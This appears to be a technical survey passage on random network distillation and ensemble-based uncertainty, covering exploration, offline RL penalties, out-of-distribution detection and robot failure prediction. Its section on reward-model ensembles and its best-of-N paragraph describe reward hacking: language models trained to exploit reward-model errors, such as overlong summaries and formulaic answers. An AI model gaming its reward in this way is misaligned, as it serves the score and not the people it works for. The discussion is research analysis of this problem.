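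The coverage test is stronger evidence for the objection to reward bonuses than the comparison on DeepSea with rewards, because in that comparison the greedy updates that suit VBE also make ACB and RND fail.

### Six Atari games

Wahab and colleagues tested the methods on six Atari games for 25 million steps, with three runs each. All methods used Double DQN and a bonus scale of 10. VBE's ten members shared a frozen random network that processed the images, and only their output heads were trained. VBE consistently outperformed bootstrapped DQN but had mixed results against the reward bonuses.

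| Game | ACB compared with VBE | RND compared with VBE |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Similar, slightly better near the end | Very similar |
| Pong | Early progress, then a worse policy | Very similar |
| Qbert | Settled on a worse policy | Very similar |
| Pitfall | Similar | Slightly better |
| Gravitar | Slower at first, then better | Much better at first, then similar |
| Private Eye | Poor, as was VBE | Poor, as was VBE |

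In Private Eye, VBE found higher rewards more often than the others, though no method did well. With three runs per game, small differences such as those in Breakout and Pitfall could easily be due to chance.

VBE looked stronger in Wahab's earlier experiments, where it greatly outperformed the other methods in four of the six games over 12 million steps. In that comparison, ACB and RND used PPO with one copy of the game instead of the usual 128. They learned much faster when Wahab rebuilt them on Double DQN, although VBE still did best in four games. Much of the initial gap therefore came from the training algorithm, not the bonus. The later runs were also longer and used more ensemble members for VBE, so it is unclear which change removed most of its remaining lead.

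No single bonus scale suited every game. Reducing it from 10 to 1 helped VBE considerably in Gravitar, but in Pitfall its performance started well and then deteriorated after 10 million steps. Training the image network as well as the heads slightly improved results in Breakout and Pong. Wahab and colleagues say it is hard to tell why a method succeeds or fails in games this complex, and they present the experiment mainly as evidence that VBE works with images.

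## When the error is small on unfamiliar inputs or large on familiar ones

A random-target estimate can be wrong for reasons other than chance. The prediction error may be near zero on an input unlike any in the training data, or stay large on one that has appeared thousands of times. The causes are how the predictor extrapolates, which features it receives, how it is trained and, when the input includes an action, how the network combines that action with the state.

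### When the predictor extrapolates correctly

Suppose the target is the line 3 + 2x and the predictor is also a line, with a learned intercept and slope. The training inputs x = 0 and x = 1 have labels 3 and 5. Only one line passes through both points, so the trained predictor equals the target everywhere. Its error at x = 1,000 is zero, although the nearest training input is 999 away.

The theorem in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* compares the error with the uncertainty of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of random targets. A Bayesian who knows that a function is a line, and has measured two points on it exactly, is also certain of its value at x = 1,000, so an error of zero there is consistent with the theorem. This doesn't justify using the error as an uncertainty estimate for the real quantity, unless that quantity is also a line. An ensemble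 of lines fitted to two real labels would also agree at x = 1,000, so the problem comes from the class of functions rather than the random targets.

If the targets are noise instead, a line fitted to independent standard normal labels y₀ and y₁ at the same two inputs predicts −999y₀ + 1,000y₁ at x = 1,000, which has a standard deviation of about 1,414. Noisy labels leave the slope uncertain, and a Bayesian who assumed label noise with standard deviation 1 would also be uncertain about it.

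As in the earlier bandit example, the error of a linear predictor trained without noise is nonzero only for inputs with a component in directions absent from the data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this property to make best-of-N sampling more conservative. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, so it can select answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. In the paper's simplified model, the training data lie only in a subspace V, and choosing the highest-scoring answer fails because of the part of an input that lies outside V. If the target and the starting predictor are random matrices with m outputs and entries of variance 1/m, the expected squared error after training is twice the squared length of that part. The paper also analyses a network with one hidden layer.

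This model also gives a bound that holds for all inputs at once, whereas the earlier bounds each applied to a single input. By standard results on random matrices, if V leaves out 100 dimensions and the networks have 400 outputs, the squared error is roughly between 0.25 and 2.25 times its expected value for every input. If the networks have fewer outputs than V has missing dimensions, the error is zero along some direction outside V, as also happens with too few noise regressors.

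Neural networks rarely copy a random target as exactly as a line does, but they can copy it closely enough that the error is small on unfamiliar inputs. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) worked with robot simulations whose states are short lists of numbers, not images. They found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs too, so they gave both networks four layers. A user can test for this problem because the target's output is the correct label for any input. If the error on deliberately distorted inputs is no larger than on training inputs, the estimate can't be used to detect that distortion.

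### Features that leave out what is new

A regressor cannot distinguish two game screens with the same features, so visiting one reduces the bonus for the other, even if the program has never seen it.

ACB can take its features from the policy network's last hidden layer or from the gradient with respect to all its weights. Training optimizes the last layer for choosing actions, so it may lose details that don't affect that choice. The gradient retains more, because the derivative for a first-layer weight is the input value that the weight multiplies, times a factor from the later layers. The contents of the screen therefore enter the features directly. (In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights all over the screen, the derivative sums these products over positions.) So two screens with identical last-layer activations can have different gradients.

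Ash and colleagues compared the two kinds of features by counting the distinct states an agent visited, using a hash function to tell states apart. In the games they present as examples, the agent visited more states with gradient features, but this doesn't establish how often gradient features are better. The hash function can also count different states as one.

Gradient features have a weakness too, because they barely differ between screens on which the policy is nearly certain. Ash and colleagues treat the policy's most probable action as the correct label and take the gradient of the log loss, the negative logarithm of that action's probability. With two actions at 50% each, the gradient contains a factor of 0.5. If the policy gives one action 99%, the factor is 0.01, so the gradient is close to zero whatever the screen shows.

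Using learned features is sometimes sensible despite this risk. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) runs RND on a robot policy's internal representation of its observations instead of on raw camera images. The predictor trains on a few successful runs, and the system treats consecutive unfamiliar observations as a warning of failure. A representation that ignores wall colour prevents false alarms when that colour changes, but if it also ignores a new obstacle, the RND error gives no warning. The system also uses the policy's uncertainty about its next actions, but that signal comes from the same policy and may miss the obstacle too.

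### Features that move during training

A noise regressor's weights record past data in terms of the features at the time it trained. In the earlier two-feature example, the program has visited a state with features (1, 0) 99 times, so the state's width is 0.1. Suppose further training of the policy changes those features to (0.6, 0.8). The regressors have little data in that direction, so the width rises to 0.80 even though the program's data have not changed. Conversely, if a new state's features change from (0, 1) to (1, 0), its width falls from 1 to 0.1 before the program has visited it.

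ACB's slowly moving copy of the policy network reduces this drift. In the Atari experiments, each update moves the copy one millionth of the way toward the current policy. The pseudocode of Ash and colleagues updates the copy once per batch of 128 × 128 steps, or about 1,220 times in a run of 20 million steps. At that rate, the initial weights still make up 99.9% of the copy at the end of the run.

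The averaging therefore almost freezes the features. This removes most of the drift, and also the blind spot for confident policies, since a nearly untrained copy seldom gives any action a probability close to 1. But the features then capture very little about which parts of the screen matter in the game. The comparison between last-layer and gradient features used the same slow copy, so by this arithmetic both kinds of features came from an almost untrained network. The gradient's advantage could be smaller or larger for features that had adapted to the game.

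Ash and colleagues apply batch normalisation to the gradient features, which makes the features shift somewhat again. It rescales each feature by its mean and spread in the current batch, so a screen's features depend on the other screens in the batch. RND has less of this problem because its target stays fixed and its predictor can learn its own features. Nikulin and colleagues avoid drift altogether by training RND on a fixed dataset and freezing both networks before they train the policy, which is possible only if no new data will arrive.

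### Error that training leaves behind

A predictor that is too small, or has trained too little, makes errors on familiar inputs. The predictor in the earlier example, which removes 1% of its remaining error at each visit, still has 14% of its squared error after 99 visits. Ciosek and colleagues advise giving the predictor at least about as much capacity as its target, so that its training loss can reach zero. Nikulin and colleagues repeat this advice, but their own larger predictors sometimes generalised too well, so a bigger network is not always safer.

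A correction that treats the error on familiar inputs as noise can hide real uncertainty. It subtracts that error from every estimate and replaces negative results with zero. But the output of a fixed random network contains no noise, so error on an input outside the training set comes from missing data or a poor fit. In the earlier Gaussian process example, the best predictor has an expected squared error of 0.19 at an input closely related to the measured one and 0.99 at a distant one. If the program estimates the noise from held-out inputs that are also closely related to the measured one, it subtracts 0.19 and reports 0 and 0.80. The 0.19 was entirely due to missing data, and another measurement nearby could have reduced it.

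Estimating the leftover error from the training inputs avoids this mistake, but the corrected estimate can still be zero by chance on an unfamiliar input. Suppose the leftover is 0.04 everywhere, and an unfamiliar input adds 0.06 of real uncertainty, for an expected squared error of 0.10. With a single output and normally distributed errors, the squared error is below 0.04 in 47% of cases, which makes the corrected estimate zero. With 32 independent outputs, this happens in about 0.1% of cases.

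More training is the better remedy where it is practical. A program that only ranks inputs needs no correction, because adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change their order. The leftover error causes problems when the program uses the size of the error, for example as a penalty that should be zero for familiar actions.

### Uneven bonuses at the start, poor counts later

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, describe two inconsistencies in the RND bonus. Before training, all inputs are equally new, but their bonuses differ at random. After long training, the bonus no longer distinguishes inputs seen often from those seen a few times. Their method, DRND, uses N target networks instead of one. Each time an input occurs, DRND picks one target at random and uses its output as the label. The predictor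 approaches the mean of the labels drawn so far, which tends to get closer to the average over all targets as the number of visits grows.

For one output, let f be the prediction, μ the mean of the N target outputs and σ² their variance. DRND adds two bonuses with constant weights. One is (f − μ)², and the other is

√((f² − μ²)/σ²).

After n visits, an ideal predictor returns the mean of n random draws, so the average of f² is μ² + σ²/n. The fraction under the root is therefore an unbiased estimate of 1/n, and the root estimates the usual bonus 1/√n. RND is the special case that has one target and uses only the squared gap. The Coin Flip Network corresponds to using targets of +1 and −1 with only the count estimate.

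Yang and colleagues treat the bonuses as a probability distribution over inputs and compare it with the ideal distribution using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. Averaged over 100 randomly chosen datasets, the divergence from a uniform distribution before training was 0.0377 for RND and 0.0070 for DRND. After training, the divergence from a distribution proportional to 1/√n was 0.0946 for RND and 0.0476 for DRND.

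Their theory doesn't explain why the KL divergence at the start falls from 0.0377 to 0.0070. For linear networks, they prove that the expected initial bonus is proportional to 1 + 1/N. Going from one target to very many therefore halves all bonuses and the differences between them, but leaves their ratios the same. The KL divergence ignores a common factor, so this halving doesn't change it. A simpler way to even out the initial bonuses is to add outputs. If the errors are independent, going from 32 outputs to 512 reduces the random variation in the mean squared error from 25% to the 6% calculated earlier.

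The count estimate can also be far from the correct value, or negative. Suppose there are two targets and their outputs for some input are 1 and 3, so μ is 2 and σ² is 1. After one visit the prediction is 1 or 3, and the fraction is −3 or 5. The average is 1, as it should be, but neither value is close to it, and −3 has no real square root. Dividing the other bonus by the variance gives (f − μ)²/σ², which is 1 in both cases. This alternative is also unbiased for every n, and it is never negative.

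The difference grows with the number of visits. The term 2μ(f − μ) in f² − μ² averages to zero but adds noise of size 2|μ|/(σ√n) to the estimate of 1/n. With ten random targets, μ is typically about a third of σ, so after 100 visits the added noise is about 0.06 per output, six times the true value of 0.01. Coin flips don't have this problem because μ is zero.

Yang and colleagues report that after training, the count estimate is closer to 1/√n (divergence 0.0396) than the squared gap is (0.0703). But an ideal squared gap is proportional to 1/n, and they did not take its square root before comparing it with 1/√n. The test therefore favours the count estimate and does not show whether the root of the squared gap would match 1/√n equally well.

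With PPO, DRND learned faster than RND and reached higher final scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture, averaged over five runs. It also did best on most tasks with a simulated robot hand, but had no noticeable advantage on the task of turning a pen. The extra targets need no training, so they add little computation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* uses normally distributed labels to address the same inconsistency.

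### Penalising unseen actions in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Suppose the best recorded action in some state is worth 0.5, and the value network assigns 0.9 to an action that never occurs in the data. An online program would try that action and correct the estimate, but an offline program can't, so it uses the 0.9 to value earlier states and learns to choose that action.

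Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, therefore subtract a novelty bonus instead of adding one. They subtract it from the estimated value of the next action, not from the recorded reward, because every recorded action is familiar and has a bonus near zero. The training target becomes

r + γ(q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)),

where b is the bonus and a′ the action that the policy would take next.

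Rezaeifar and colleagues report that RND performed poorly as the bonus and did not separate recorded actions from others well enough, so they used the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder instead. They suggest RND did poorly because it was designed for images and discrete actions. Random convolutional networks extract meaningful features from images, but a random network may not do the same for a robot's joint angles and forces.

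Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on recordings of a simulated walking robot and got the opposite result. They compared the bonus for recorded actions, recorded actions with added noise, and random actions. RND separated them about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained value networks. The only difference they found in the public code of Rezaeifar and colleagues was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target, which could leave error on familiar actions. They don't claim to have found the cause, since Rezaeifar and colleagues did not list the settings behind their published results.

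Even so, a policy trained with this bonus as a penalty did badly. Nikulin and colleagues built it on soft actor–critic (SAC), in which a critic network estimates the values of actions and an actor network adjusts its actions by gradient ascent on those estimates. They suspected that the actor could not find actions with a low bonus. To check, they removed the critic and trained the actor only to minimise the bonus, apart from a term that encourages randomness. The actor should then have learned to imitate the recorded actions. With most target designs, the bonus stayed far above its level on the data, and the actor's distance from the recorded actions sometimes grew.

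The cause was how the target network combined state and action. The simple design joins them into one list of inputs. In the design that worked, the target computes hidden activations h from the action, and the state then scales and shifts them:

γ(s) ⊙ h + β(s),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and γ(s) here is a list of scaling factors, not the discount factor. This is feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), and Nikulin and colleagues apply it in the target's second-to-last layer. On a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions, the directions of steepest descent under the simple design were noisy and pointed to the recorded actions only from close by. With FiLM they were smooth and pointed there from everywhere. A bonus can thus rank actions correctly and still give an actor nothing to follow.

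The predictor's design also affects performance. With a FiLM target, a predictor that joins state and action averaged 89.6 on six tasks, while one that multiplies them in its first layer, as the resulting method SAC-RND does, averaged 99.9. The table gives average scores on 18 datasets of simulated running and hopping and six of a four-legged robot in a maze. Scores are normalised so that 100 is about expert level.

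| Method | Source of caution | Locomotion | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 16.2 | 0 |
| CQL | Lower values for unseen actions | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| SAC-N | Up to 500 value networks | 84.4 | – |
| EDAC | Up to 50 value networks | 85.2 | – |
| RORL | Up to 20 value networks | 85.7 | 65.2 |
| MSG | Ensemble of value networks | – | 83.6 |
| SAC-RND, Nikulin and colleagues | RND with FiLM | 85.2 | 76.6 |
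| SAC-RND, as quoted by Yang and colleagues | RND with FiLM | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| SAC-DRND | DRND | 86.0 | 76.0 |

SAC-RND matches EDAC without an ensemble. On the 15 locomotion datasets that RORL's average covers, SAC-RND averages 82.3 and RORL 85.7. The gap between their reported averages is misleadingly narrow because SAC-RND's includes other datasets. SAC-RND also trains much faster than the largest ensembles. A million updates took 20 minutes, compared with 13 minutes for SAC with two value networks and 424 minutes for SAC with 500.

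The maze scores vary widely between runs. On one maze dataset, Nikulin and colleagues report a score of 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7 over four runs. Yang and colleagues take their SAC-RND scores from a later benchmark, where the maze average is almost 16 points lower than Nikulin and colleagues report. DRND's advantage over RND depends on this choice. Compared with Nikulin and colleagues' scores, DRND is 0.8 points higher in locomotion and 0.6 points lower in the mazes.

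The need to tune the size of the penalty remains a practical weakness. Nikulin and colleagues chose a multiplier separately for each dataset, and in locomotion the best values ranged from 0.1 to 25. They found that satisfactory results required testing at least five trained policies in the real task, which may not be possible for someone who chose offline learning because trials are dangerous.

More recent work uses the error for a different purpose or replaces the random target. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains the predictor only on an expert's transitions from one state to the next, and uses the error as a reward signal that penalises behaviour unlike the expert's. If the predictor accidentally extrapolated to a clumsy transition, its error there would be small and the method would treat the transition as expert. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains one diffusion model (a network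 that removes artificial noise) to recover recorded actions from noisy versions, given the state, and another to recover the states. It uses both models to detect unfamiliar actions, then sorts those actions into classes so that it can regularise them selectively instead of penalising them all.

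## When novelty differs from the uncertainty that matters

A random-target estimate can measure novelty accurately and still poorly indicate the error of a real prediction. Suppose a price model has trained on the sales of 1,000 flats in each of two districts. In one district the price follows floor area closely, and in the other it varies sharply from street to street. If the descriptions of the flats vary in the same way in both districts, RND's error on a new flat will be about the same in either, but the price model's error will be much larger in the second.

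### Easy and hard inputs can look equally new

The prices affect neither the RND error nor the variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings. This is a fair defence of random targets if the fixed settings suit the quantity the model has to predict, because the labels then add no information about the variance.

In practice, people often use the labels to choose the settings. A common covariance function is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two inputs and the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the function's values at those inputs become unrelated as r grows. After one exact measurement, the variance at a distance of 1 is 0.11 if ℓ is 3 and 0.98 if ℓ is 0.5. Fitting ℓ tends to give a longer scale when the labels vary smoothly and a shorter one when they vary erratically, so the labels influence the uncertainty. In RND, the architecture and the initial weights serve the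 same role as ℓ, but the price data don't change them.

A fitted ℓ would still treat the two districts alike if it had the same value in both. The defence therefore requires settings that are right for every part of the input space, such as a length scale that varies with location.

Real labels can correct some of this afterwards. Multiplying the RND error by a constant can make its average match the price model's average squared error on sales that neither model trained on. This corrects the overall size of the estimates but leaves their ranking unchanged, so the estimate remains too low in the erratic district. A separate constant for each district would help, but only in districts with sales to fit it to.

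### A model too simple for the task

A model can also be wrong about inputs that appear thousands of times in its training data. Suppose the true function is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, and the model is a straight line. With plenty of evenly spaced data, the best-fitting line is y = 1/3. It is off by 1/3 at x = 0 and by 2/3 at x = 1, and more data doesn't help. In an ensemble of lines, every member ends up close to this one, so their predictions hardly differ. If the random target is also a line, the predictor fits it with zero error.

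Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, call this source of error model inadequacy, and distinguish it from uncertainty about the parameters, which comes from limited data. They trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 noiseless examples of the curve

y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x),

with x between −1 and 2. The large network had three hidden layers of 64 units, the medium one a single layer of 2,048 units and the small one a single layer of 64.

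They measured parameter uncertainty in four ways. One was an ordinary ensemble, and two were ensembles with the random functions of Osband and colleagues, with and without resampled data. The fourth was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and measures the spread of repeated predictions. They compared all four with a learned variance, for which the network outputs a variance s along with its prediction m and minimises

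(y − m)²/(2s) + ½ log s.

If the network can't reduce its squared error e² at some input, this loss is smallest when s equals e². The learned variance therefore estimates the squared error, whether the error comes from noise or from an inadequate model.

The large network fitted the curve, and its ensemble variance was large outside the training interval, as it should be. The medium and small networks did not fit the whole curve. Their learned variance showed where the errors were, but the other four methods did not. A single layer of 2,048 units can in principle approximate this curve closely, so the medium network probably failed because 300 passes over the data were too few. Ensemble members can give the same wrong answer because they were all trained too briefly, even if their architecture is adequate.

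Abbas and colleagues did not test RND, but it should have the same blind spot. Its error on familiar inputs depends on how well the predictor can fit the random network, and a more complicated real function doesn't make the random network harder to fit.

Their second experiment shows how much damage this can do. The program had to swing up a simulated gymnast with two joined limbs, a task called Acrobot. It learned a model of the motion, used it to simulate several steps ahead, and updated its action values from the result. When the model had 64 or 128 hidden units, this planning could speed up learning compared with a DQN that did no planning. When it had only 16 or 4, planning could severely damage learning.

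Abbas and colleagues then made the program rely less on uncertain simulations by weighting each simulation length in proportion to exp(−u/0.1), where u is the total uncertainty of the simulated steps. For example, if there were only two simulations, a short one with u = 0.05 and a longer one with u = 0.35, their weights would be 95% and 5%. When u came from the learned variance, the program learned faster than it did without planning, even with the 4-unit model. When u came from an ensemble's variance, the program did about as well at first, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training.

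In an ensemble of 20 models with learned variances, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the true squared error fell during training, probably because the members converged on similar wrong predictions. The learned variance's correlation with the error rose. Throughout training, the sum of the two variances correlated with the error more strongly than either alone. An RND error might replace the ensemble variance in this sum, but Abbas and colleagues did not test this.

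Neither experiment contained any noise, so the learned variance could only reflect the model's own errors. In a noisy task, it would reflect both the noise and those errors. That may be acceptable if a program uses the variance to decide how far to trust a simulation, but a program that used it as an exploration bonus would seek out noise.

### The noisy television

The noisy-television problem is a thought experiment about such a program. Suppose the program explores a maze and its bonus is its error in predicting the next screen. One wall has a television with a button that changes the channel at random. If the two channels are equally likely, one black (0) and one white (1), the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 at every press. The rest of the maze gradually becomes predictable, so the program ends up pressing the button forever.

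RND avoids this version of the problem because it computes the label from the screen that appears. The black and white screens each have a fixed label, so the predictor learns both labels and the bonus fades, even though nobody can predict which screen will come next.

A television that shows static is a harder case, because every image is new. Suppose each image has 84 × 84 = 7,056 independent random pixels with mean zero, and both the target and the predictor are linear. After the predictor has trained fully on n < 7,056 images, its expected squared error on a new image is 1 − n/7,056 times the initial error. Training on 1,000 images therefore removes only 14% of the error. With noise targets, the squared width for a repeated screen falls to 0.01 after 100 visits, but the squared width for a new image of static falls that far only after training on about 700,000 others.

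A neural target network takes even longer to learn because its output also depends on combinations of pixels. The product of any of about 25 million pairs of pixels may affect the output. Static can therefore remain novel for longer than a practical training run.

The bonus correctly measures novelty here, since the program hasn't seen these images before, but learning about them doesn't help it get rewards. Noise that affects all screens equally, such as camera grain, matters less for exploration because it adds roughly the same amount to every bonus. The program gets trapped only if it can choose to go where the noise is.

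Learned features can remove some of the noise. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports that RND worked much better on the internal features of a robot's policy than on raw camera images, where it can't separate visual noise from signs of failure and may raise many false alarms. But the features may also leave out something important, as with the obstacle in the previous section.

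### Errors that ensemble members share

An ensemble trained on real labels can learn which differences between inputs matter, but its members can still be wrong in the same way. Suppose the members overestimate a price by 30 thousand on average, and their predictions have a standard deviation of 5 thousand. Their disagreement reflects only the 5 thousand. Adding members makes the average prediction steadier, but it stays about 30 thousand too high.

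This happens in practice with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores, so the training favors any answer that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. An ensemble could help if its members overrated different answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested whether they do. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing summaries consistent with their source.

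On data like the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models with the same pretraining also rated that answer highly, while models with different pretraining rated it significantly lower. This gap persisted in the larger models. When choosing the best of 16 post summaries or assistant answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time.

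If all the members of an ensemble start from the same pretrained model, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, and those that differed in pretraining generalised better.

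Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In these cases, all the ensemble members made similar errors. They had also learned from the same human comparisons, which a new pretraining seed doesn't change. If people in the data tended to prefer longer answers, for example, every member could learn to overrate length.

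Training several models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different reward-model design, summarises some of this work. In one approach, the members share a single network and each has only its own final linear layer. In another, each member has its own low-rank adaptation, a small trainable change to the shared network's weights. A comparison found the second approach more effective against reward hacking, which fits the pattern that members need to differ in more than their last layer. But in both approaches the members start from one pretrained model, so neither addresses the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

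An RND error could detect some reward hacking that an ensemble misses, because it can be high on an unfamiliar answer even when all the reward models agree. It would not help with an ordinary-looking answer that human raters overrate in their comparisons.

Ensemble members may also disagree less because they are large. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from a simple case in which each member is the average of M independent networks. If single networks have variance v at some input, the averages have variance v/M, which is less than 2% of v with 64 networks per member. The networks inside each member still disagree as much as before, but comparing only their averages misses most of that disagreement.

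Kirsch tested this by grouping 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of ten kinds of object. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on pictures of house numbers collapsed, and they slowly got worse at telling these pictures from the familiar photographs.

Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may average over its own units in a similar way. In a test on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same. Yet they were slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing, so their disagreement still ranked the inputs well. An alarm threshold chosen for a small network could therefore be too high for a larger one.

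The theoretical explanation is less secure. Kirsch speculates that the effect is connected to infinitely wide networks, which he describes as converging to the same function from every random start. With the usual scaling of the initial weights, this description conflicts with the earlier formula for ensemble variance, which stays above zero away from the data. That variance vanishes only if the initial outputs are zero or shrink as the network gets wider. The shrinking disagreement in the experiments therefore needs another explanation, possibly averaging inside the network.

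### Novelty and out-of-distribution detection

Many methods try to detect inputs from outside the training distribution by examining a classifier's features or its uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach is wrong in principle, because an input can come from outside that distribution without having unusual features or making the classifier uncertain. For example, a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

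A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A standard measure of distance in feature space gave a dog a higher score than a familiar image 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

Methods based on uncertainty about the label failed for a different reason. Some ordinary training photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly uncertain. These methods could distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones with only about 60% probability. The classifier can also label unfamiliar images confidently. Across 14 models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

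Li and colleagues do not include RND in their main experiments, and their objections apply to it only in part. Label uncertainty is not a problem for RND because it does not predict classes. For example, its error on a photograph with several objects will be small if similar photographs were common in training. Missing features are a problem only when RND runs on the features of a trained network. On raw images it can still distinguish dogs from cats, but it also reacts to noise.

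Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier had more than 5% error on a difficult set. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features, but the experiment shows this only for linear classifiers, so a nonlinear detector such as RND could in principle do better.

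Li and colleagues improved the distance measure by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. This problem applies fully to RND, because its random target network fixes the weight of each direction before anyone knows what kind of novelty will occur.

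Li and colleagues also object that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, more training data made detection worse. The linear bandit shows when this happens. Suppose the second feature has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training data, and is uncorrelated with the first. After 10,000 examples with λ = 1, the corresponding entry of S is about 101, so the input (0, 1) has a width of about 0.1. An option tried 99 times has the same width, even though (0, 1) lies ten standard deviations from the mean in its second feature.

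If the second feature had always been exactly zero, the width would have stayed at 1 no matter how much data arrived. The objection therefore holds only in directions where familiar inputs vary at least a little.

In this example the width is right for exploration. If the reward is linear, the data determine the value at (0, 1), and another trial there would teach the program little. But the same width would be misleading if used to detect unusual inputs.

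A model of the training distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues consider familiar inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones with mean 2 and the same variance. The true density of the familiar inputs ranks x by its distance from zero, and it rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one 86% of the time. Ranking by x itself raises this to 92%, but choosing that ranking requires knowing that unfamiliar inputs tend to have larger values of x. An RND error that grows equally in both directions is also limited to 86%.

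Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but acknowledge that training examples representative of future novel inputs are often unavailable. They also point out that users want the model to keep working instead of raising an alarm after many changes, such as noisier images or a different hospital's scanner. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not identify which ones the model can handle.

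### Predicting a robot's failures

FIPER, presented in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tries to predict failure itself by combining RND on the policy's internal features with the uncertainty of the robot's planned actions. The predictor trains on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real-world tasks.

To measure action uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of action sequences from the policy, divides the action space into cells and computes the entropy at each future step. Entropy is more useful than variance here because a robot may have several good options. Suppose half of 32 sampled actions pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right. Their variance is large, but they occupy only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 actions fell into 32 different cells, the entropy would be 5 bits.

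FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. The table shows averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns, and the last column gives the time of correct alarms as a share of the maximum run length.

| Signal | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
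|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 89% | 45% | 67% | 18% |
| Action entropy alone | 92% | 56% | 74% | 25% |
| Both required | 92% | 65% | 78% | 30% |

Novelty alone gave the earliest warning but raised an alarm in more than half of successful runs. Such false alarms are expected when a policy can cope with some unfamiliar situations. When sorting blocks into boxes, the robot still succeeded in 57% of runs in which block sizes and box positions differed from training. Novelty did worst in a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped object into place. Its balanced accuracy there was 55%, compared with 71% for action entropy.

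A density model of the same features had a balanced accuracy of 69%, about the same as RND's, but it detected only 55% of failures and its alarms came later.

Novelty helps less consistently than the averages suggest. In the three simulated tasks, adding it to action entropy improved balanced accuracy by at most one percentage point. Most of the average gain comes from the real task of pushing a chair under a table, where balanced accuracy rose from 80% to 96%. That task had only 20 test runs, so a few runs account for much of the difference. The comparison also uses each signal's best-performing window length and threshold type across the test tasks, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

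The robot also failed when the task was unchanged, in 11% of sorting runs, 40% of block-stacking runs and 60% of runs with the T-shaped object. Yet these failed runs had higher novelty scores on average than successful runs under altered conditions. One reason may be that the predictor was trained only on successful runs, so a run that starts normally and then goes wrong soon produces unfamiliar observations. Training only on successful runs thus adds information about the outcome that RND's targets don't contain.

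Requiring both signals misses failures in which only one rises. With a constant threshold, the system detected 59% of failures when it required both signals and 93% when either was enough. The stricter rule raised no alarm in 87% of successes, compared with 43% for the looser one. The paper recommends the looser rule where a missed failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

FIPER's mathematical guarantee limits only false alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions, not missed failures. It doesn't apply to the time-varying thresholds behind the 78% in the table. It also requires the runs used to set the thresholds to be separate from those used to train RND, but the experiments used the same runs for both. A predictor usually has smaller errors on its own training data, so thresholds set on those errors may be too low and cause extra false alarms on new runs.
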